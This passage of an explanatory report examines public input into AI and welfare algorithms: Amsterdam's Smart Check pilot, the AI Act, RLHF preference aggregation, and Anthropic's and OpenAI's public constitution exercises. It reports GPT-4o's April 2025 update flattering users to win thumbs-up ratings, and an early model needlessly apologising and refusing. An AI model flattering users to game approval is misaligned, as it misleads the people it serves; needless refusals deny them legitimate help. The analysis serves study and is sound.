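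A veto for the council of benefit recipients would also have been problematic, because its members were not elected by all recipients and other residents have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. A more limited rule would require the elected city council to vote before any pilot that the affected group's representatives oppose. Amsterdam's city council voted on Smart Check only after the pilot was over.

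By then the Participation Council no longer existed. The city abolished it in January 2024 because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The executive had proposed the abolition about two weeks after ending the pilot, though the timing alone does not show a connection. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with more support from city staff. Like the old council, it can only advise, and former members of that council cannot join, so that others get a turn.

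### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not let affected people refuse a system either. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The assessment must set out which groups are likely to be affected, the specific harms they could face, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the national authority that supervises the market.

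Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk, and a model like Smart Check would probably be one of them. The Act makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, as Smart Check did.

Article 27 does not require a public body to consult anyone affected. Under recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, bodies "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes slightly further. It requires organisations carrying out its impact assessments to seek the views of the people whose data they use, "where appropriate".

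Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch national welfare law, requires each city to let people on benefits or their representatives advise early on policy proposals, put subjects on the agenda and receive the information they need. Amsterdam created both of its advisory councils to comply with it.

The AI Act's duty to carry out an assessment was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and postponed the duty for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

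## User ratings as the training target: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise the city. ChatGPT's users had no council, but OpenAI used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly in training. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings. The updated chatbot flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

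### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can define a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots to suit people, relies on such choices. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the raters' choices. They usually assume that a choice depends only on *d*, the first answer's score minus the second's:

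chance of choosing the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters chose answer A over answer B, and there were no other comparisons, A would end up about 0.4 points ahead.

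The chatbot then writes practice answers, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting version. Without that limit, it would learn to give only the highest-scoring answer, so if raters split 60–40 in favor of answer A, every user would get A.

### A new signal from the thumbs

OpenAI published a short explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy means agreement or praise that the facts don't justify. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to please human judges without improving the answers.

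According to OpenAI's longer account, the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. The April update changed how the model handled memory, newer data and user feedback, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

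The weights determine which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.72 to 0.58. If they carry half, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI did not give the real weights or explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a score.

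OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since people often like being agreed with, but the company called it an early assessment. It did not describe a test that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The memory feature, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

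### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI evaluated the update with sets of test questions, safety checks and hands-on trials by expert staff. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The test questions and the A/B test gave favourable results.

OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. In England's emergency departments, a separate survey of patients had exposed the gaming of waiting times, but OpenAI's release process included no separate test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety checks that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

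Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against users' approval and released the update. YouTube's managers had faced a similar choice over tabloid-style videos, but they trusted their own judgement and accepted a fall in watch time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the chatbot had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday OpenAI agreed something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

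OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block future releases even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and announce even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

These changes mostly gave OpenAI's staff more power to overrule users' ratings. That was sensible, since users' approval had misled the company, but it did little to give users a say in the objective. On that, OpenAI said only that it was "exploring" ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

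### Whether chatbots flatter people less now

Researchers still described sycophancy as a problem in 2026. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper about chatbots and well-being, cites a 2025 study in which models endorsed users' questionable views of their situation far more often than people did. It also cites a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes research suggesting that sycophancy can make users feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

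This is better evidence that flattery does harm than of a trend. The 2025 study cannot show how later models behave, and Anderson and colleagues do not compare one company's models before and after it tried to fix the problem. They recommend that companies rerun the same tests after every major update, which would make such a comparison possible. They also note that users who disliked excessive agreement complained again when a chatbot seemed cold, so a company that follows complaints alone could alternate between making its chatbot too agreeable and too cold.

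### Do ratings count as participation?

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the update. If one in a thousand rated an answer, 500,000 people would have influenced the model, far more than took part in Boston or Pittsburgh. But a participatory loop also requires the organisers to show people what has changed and ask them again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and the raters could not see how their ratings had affected it.

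Users also rate single answers before they know the consequences. Anderson and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. After several weeks of such answers, the user may have put off an honest look at the relationship, but none of the ratings would reflect this. Answers can also affect people who don't rate them, such as the partner of a user who asks for advice about a quarrel.

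Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't record users' reasons. A user might give a thumbs down because an answer was wrong, rude, too long or true but unwelcome. A user who thinks OpenAI should not train its chatbot to win approval cannot say so by rating an answer. The public complaints in April 2025 were more informative because people could name the problem.

On Arnstein's ladder, user ratings are consultation at most, and less than that for users who don't know how the company uses their clicks. Paid raters do not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if a company pools the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the chatbot follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

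### What pooling loses

Even if every rater chose wisely, combining their choices would discard information. Suppose 100 people value two answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60 to 40. B's average value is still almost twice as high, because the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority gets nothing from it.

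Nobody can tell this from the votes alone. Suppose instead that the 60 people valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. The votes would be the same, but A would have the higher average, 0.80 against 0.24. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, however many it has.

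They also prove that standard training ranks answers by the Borda count, the voting method used in the Pittsburgh food-rescue project. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. In Pittsburgh, researchers chose the method, and participants decided how many votes each group should have. In RLHF, the Borda ranking is a by-product of fitting scores to people's choices, and a person's influence depends on how many comparisons they supply.

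Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Averaging how much people care would protect the poorer students here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a few people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

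Pooling ratings made under different instructions causes similar trouble. In one part of a public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other part they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

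The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of the jailbreaks. The model trained on harmlessness did so for 4 percent, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of the jailbreaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then built a version that estimates a range of scores for each answer to detect disagreement in the data. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The experiment tested the reward models' scores, not a chatbot trained on them, but it shows that developers can recover some of the disagreement that pooling hides.

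### How far the average can fall

Distortion measures how much value pooling can lose. For a given method, it is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value people actually get. In the 60–40 example, always giving answer A yields a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.9. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapted the idea from voting theory to chatbot training.

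Their model allows people to choose inconsistently, which helps because inconsistency shows how weak a preference is. Someone who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 may sometimes pick B, while someone who values them at 0 and 1 almost never picks A. If the 60 people who prefer A chose it only 73 percent of the time, A would get about 44 votes and B about 56, so B, which has the higher average value, would win. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) also explains that perfectly consistent choices hide the strength of a preference.

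Gölz and colleagues write *β* for how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β* ÷ 2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

At *β* = 10, which matches the 73 percent in the example, the limit is about 5. Whatever method developers use, some possible populations would get little more than a fifth of the best average. More raters would not remove the limit, because different populations can produce the same pattern of choices.

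A newer method called Nash learning reaches this limit by training the chatbot to give a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in comparisons. If training can change the chatbot by any amount, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least roughly *β* when *β* is large, about twice the best possible figure. If training must keep the chatbot close to its starting version, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

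The proof relies on a case like this one, with *β* = 5. Of 100 people, 97 value a popular answer at 1, a plain one at 0.2 and a quirky one at 0. The other three value the quirky answer at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Against the popular answer, the quirky one wins 3.6 percent of comparisons, mainly because of the three people who prefer it, and the plain one wins 3.2 percent. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer, the reward model scores the quirky answer above the plain one.

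Now suppose that the chatbot almost never gave the popular answer before training, and that training can't change that by much. That leaves the other two answers, and the chatbot learns to give the quirky one. The average value is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the plain answer. Pooling can therefore fail a large majority as well as a minority, depending on which answers the raters compared.

Such cases show what could happen but not what usually happens. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then evaluated the results on ratings they had held back. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that can give different answers to different groups.

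Coffee is a much easier subject than politics or personal advice. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it would not reduce sycophancy in a group whose members like flattery.

### Arrow's theorem

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow as a reason to be wary of pooling. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

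- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order those two options.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the second condition. Suppose three people rank X, Y, Z and two people rank Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points, ahead of X with 6 and Z with 2. Without Z, X beats Y by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Likewise, adding a third answer to a set of comparisons can change which of the first two the reward model scores higher.

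In the same example, the three supporters of X could cheat by pretending to prefer Z to Y. X would then win with 6 points to Z's 5 and Y's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do not consider such misreporting a major problem for today's chatbots, but expect it to become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

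Taking a majority vote on each pair of options doesn't solve the problem, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. Such a proof must assume that people's rankings vary enough, since people who all agree never produce a cycle.

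Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to the probabilities of people's choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. The theorem does not show that training on many people's preferences is hopeless, or that every method is equally bad. If people could report how much they valued each answer on a common scale, averaging their reports would avoid Arrow's conflict, as it does in the 60–40 table, but it is hard to get numbers that mean the same thing for everyone.

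The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that a developer who combines conflicting preferences has to choose which reasonable condition to give up, and cannot settle that choice by collecting more data. Training a separate model for each user would avoid the choice for private matters such as tone, but it would still leave out other people whom the answers affect.

### Training on long-term well-being

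Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot should act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, the company would ask consenting users about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. Established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, could help with evaluation.

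They describe three ways to turn such outcomes into training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what happened afterwards, so that training favours those that left people with less regret.

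Critics may find this paternalistic, and follow-up questions could threaten privacy or produce unreliable data. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode and could overrule the chatbot, and that the chatbot would have to give reasons when it disagreed. They add that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement, without checking the long-term results. They concede that default settings and labels could still steer people.

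The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI and then gradually lost expertise. Neither study involved training a chatbot on delayed outcomes.

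Facebook's experience is also a warning, since the company set out to improve well-being and ended up counting comments. A chatbot trained to reduce the regret users report might learn to persuade them that their bad decisions were good.

### Optimising for the effects on each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, would replace pooled choices with a calculation of how a system affects each person. They first estimate each person's preferences from that person's own choices. They then look for the system that maximises

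*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

where no *U* may fall below a floor, *b*. Each *U* measures how much better the system's choices suit a person than a coin toss between the options would, and each *w* is that person's weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this is a fairly simple optimisation problem. A designer can also add other limits, such as letting people lose something only if others gain enough.

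In the 60–40 example, always giving answer B produces the best average, 0.70, but leaves each of the 60 people 0.05 below the 0.55 they would average with a coin toss. If the floor is zero, meaning nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the system has to give A and B equally often, and the overall average falls to 0.53. A designer who allowed people to lose 0.05 could keep B. Someone has to choose the floor, as with the weights in Boston's timetable.

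Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to choices about kidney allocation, self-driving-car dilemmas, chatbot answers and food rescue, the last using data from the Pittsburgh project. For the chatbot answers, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people. Pooled training and maximising the total without a floor both left some of them worse off than a coin toss would. A floor prevented such losses but reduced the average, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate.

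These results are calculated from past choices, and nobody used the resulting systems. The method also assumes that a person's preferences add up across measurable features of an answer, like the scoring formula in Pittsburgh. Its main weakness for chatbots is that it infers welfare from what people choose. If someone picks flattering answers, the calculation counts flattery as good for them. The method could therefore pool preferences more fairly and still produce a flattering chatbot, as the April 2025 update did.

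### Deliberating about the rules

Companies could also ask people what rules a chatbot should follow, and give them time to discuss it. A group could hear evidence about flattery and dependence, then decide when a chatbot should disagree with its user. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should help people flourish. But it warns against treating well-being as one quantity to maximise, and says users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues.

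Their paper sets out a research programme and does not test whether deliberation reduces sycophancy. The Pittsburgh project offers some indirect evidence, since writing rules helped at least one volunteer decide what mattered. But participants wrote their rules individually, so the project is stronger evidence for the value of reflection than for the value of debate.

Deliberation would let people question the objective, which a thumbs-up button does not. But a rule has little effect unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. The update broke that rule because the reward signals favoured agreement and no release test checked for sycophancy.

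## Public input into the written rules of Claude and ChatGPT

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to shape AI, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules the participants agreed on. Two years later OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers, and used their judgements to revise its Model Spec. Anthropic's participants had more influence over the text, but Anthropic used it to train only a research model. The Model Spec applies to OpenAI's real products, but the company decided which of its participants' views to adopt.

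### Training a model on a list of principles

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or direct a language model. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, the chatbot writes two answers to each of a large set of prompts, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices train a reward model, as human raters' choices do in RLHF. Anthropic still used human ratings to teach helpfulness, but used the constitution instead to teach harmlessness.

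Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's first report on the experiment, acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values.

### Who took part and how they voted

The survey firm PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow it to balance the sample by race, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper that followed the first report.

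People could take part only if they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read a news article about it. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic or nonsensical statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than discussing the technology and reading about it, so the sample may have included too many people interested in AI even if it matched the country on age and income.

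Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for finding out what large groups think. It showed them short statements, and they marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure". After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on, but they could not discuss them with each other. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.

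The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but that appears to be the average per statement. The average per person is 38.

### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis represents each person's votes as a row of numbers and plots each row as a point on a two-dimensional map. It uses the two dimensions on which people differ most, so people who vote alike end up close together. It then groups the points using a method called k-means, which places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In this case it found two groups. Members of each group voted similarly but did not necessarily share an age, income or party.

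Anthropic and its partner chose statements by their "group-aware consensus" score:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95 percent of A and 50 percent of B agree with a statement, 86 percent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. If 85 percent of A and 86 percent of B agree with another statement, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

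This rule lets a fairly small group block a principle that most people want, which protects minorities from having principles imposed on them. It helps a minority less when they need a principle that most people have never thought about, because a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On a typical statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. However, general principles, such as that a chatbot should be respectful, are easy to agree with, and Huang and colleagues note that people who accept a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

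### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It kept only 275, about a quarter. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and anything they considered irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a sensible reason to leave it out of a training document, but the statement also expressed a view about how the company should run its product, and the process included no other channel for that view.

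The researchers ranked the surviving statements by score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and rewrote the results as instructions to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements met it. If people had spread their votes evenly, each surviving statement would have received at most about 140 votes, few enough that a different sample could have moved some statements above the cut-off and others below it.

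Anthropic published an unusually frank list of its judgement calls. Together with those in the later paper, they cover every stage of the project:

| Stage | What the organisers decided | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A sample of US adults | Social media advertisements, or outreach through groups such as Black in AI |
| Screening | Admit only people familiar with generative AI | Spend longer teaching people about it |
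| Platform | Polis | All Our Ideas, for which the team built a prototype and dropped it at the last minute |
| Starting statements | 21 examples that the team chose | A different set of examples |
| Moderation | Remove about three-quarters of the statements | Pass demands about the product to the company |
| Length | Match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Keep every statement and use the higher-scoring ones more often in training |
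| Repetition | Merge similar statements | Keep them, so that popular ideas count for more |
| Wording | Rewrite statements as instructions | Put each statement, unchanged, into a standard template |
| Training prompts | Reuse the prompts written for Anthropic's constitution | Write prompts that suit the public's principles |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Give harmlessness less weight after early models proved annoying | Show participants both versions |
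| Evaluation | Use existing tests | Test whether the model follows its constitution |

Merging similar statements mattered because the researchers gave every principle the same importance. Three statements against racism and sexism became one principle, so a concern that participants had repeated counted only once. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic was not sure that merging the public's statements was the right choice.

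The weight on harmlessness changed the model's behaviour more than the team expected. An early version answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it called inappropriate and harmful. The team fixed this by adjusting a number used in training that no participant had voted on. Engineers therefore still decide part of the objective, even if they copy a public constitution word for word.

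### What the public asked for

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasised objectivity more, asking, for example, for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". It also wanted answers that are easy to understand and a chatbot that adapts to people with disabilities. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's constitution focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

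The constitution omits some statements, such as "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister", because few people in either group liked them. It omits others because the two groups disagreed about them, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

It also doesn't explain what to do when two of its principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say these decisions need much more human input. Models may not handle them well. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), Bao, Huang and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, affected groups disagreed or important information was missing. Four current models gave 364 answers, and only 13.7 percent fully recognised and dealt with the difficulty. The prompts were artificial and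 the test was a pilot, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but it gives some reason not to assume that a model will resolve conflicts the participants could not.

### How the model performed

Anthropic trained two small models with the same data and settings, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. It compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a model it already offered.

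| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The ratings come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They use the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues' paper calls the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant, but it labels this score "harmfulness" in its table and interprets it as helpfulness in its text. The 2023 report says there was no significant difference. Given these inconsistencies, the safest conclusion is that raters saw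 little difference between the models.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the information given cannot answer a question. For example, the model might read about an older and a younger person and be asked which one is forgetful. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and race, with an especially large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues think the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain this. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

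Both models' answers to opinion polls were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The public model resembled every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the other model did, apparently because it more often refused to give opinions. Following the public's wish for impartiality can therefore make a model answer less like the public.

The public model answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show how the models could differ but not how often they did.

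The comparison is good evidence that changing a constitution can change a model. It is weaker evidence for the value of public participation, because Anthropic's staff could have written a constitution with the same emphasis on objectivity and disability. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

### OpenAI asks about answers

OpenAI began with its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded experiments in making collective decisions about how models behave. One project, Inclusive.AI, worked with underserved groups and explored how voting rules and the distribution of votes affected the results and people's sense of fairness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this programme and similar efforts ran into shifting public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views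 on polarising issues.

OpenAI then ran its own exercise, which it described in *Collective alignment* (2025). The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their native language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. It gave each person between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

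Anthropic's participants proposed rules without seeing how a model would apply them, whereas OpenAI's participants judged particular cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models with judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to one case after another. On that view, people who judge examples provide information that general statements leave out. The drawback is that somebody must then infer the rule behind their judgements.

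To compare people's rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, a person and the model would typically order five of the six possible pairs the same way. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

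The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. The company also acknowledges that a different model might interpret the Spec differently.

### How OpenAI chose the changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranker then applied the amended Spec, and the system kept proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher could notice subtler points, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond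 to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

The automated version is a small example of metric-based governance within a participatory exercise. Its target is agreement with a set of rankings, so it could favour wording that suits the ranker without expressing what participants meant. OpenAI could have checked for this by showing participants the final proposals, but did not.

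OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals, weighing people's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that can't be seen in a single answer. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. It adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list OpenAI's main decisions. The company accepted a clarification about political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups. It also held back a proposal on erotica, which LLMBase says was deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work.

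OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content shows why a company might want the final say. A single campaign message may seem harmless, but a chatbot could write a different one for each of a million voters. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids individualised campaign messages even if a human reviews each one before it goes out. The participants had not considered that kind of risk because OpenAI had not asked them to. The company could have explained the risk and asked whether they still wanted the change. Boston's school officials missed a similar chance when they withheld their timetable until after the vote.

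### What reached the rules in force in 2026

Both companies have used some public input, but it is hard to trace in their current documents. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025 based on outside feedback, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and promised to add the changes from its August exercise to the next version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback as one influence on the document, along with new capabilities and what the company has learned about users' needs. That is too general to show which clauses of the 2026 version came from the public.

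Anthropic did not promise in its 2023 report to use the public constitution in its products. In the model card for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, the company reported adding one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights. Anthropic issued a new constitution in 2026, and it is unclear whether the public's principles influenced it.

Allen and colleagues conclude that efforts to democratise such decisions "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". This is too strong if "adopted" means that public input has changed what companies write, because Anthropic took up a principle and OpenAI accepted at least one clarification. Allen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's grants but not OpenAI's 2025 exercise, which is the best evidence against their conclusion.

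They are right, though, if adoption means that the public regularly decides anything. Neither exercise obliged the company to accept the results or hold another round. The changes OpenAI is known to have accepted were modest, and it refused or postponed the more controversial proposals. Allen and colleagues attribute this mainly to incentives, since companies gain little from giving up control and face pressure from the investors and suppliers they depend on. That is plausible, but they admit the exact barriers are hard to identify. Even a company that wanted to share power would still have difficulty combining conflicting views.

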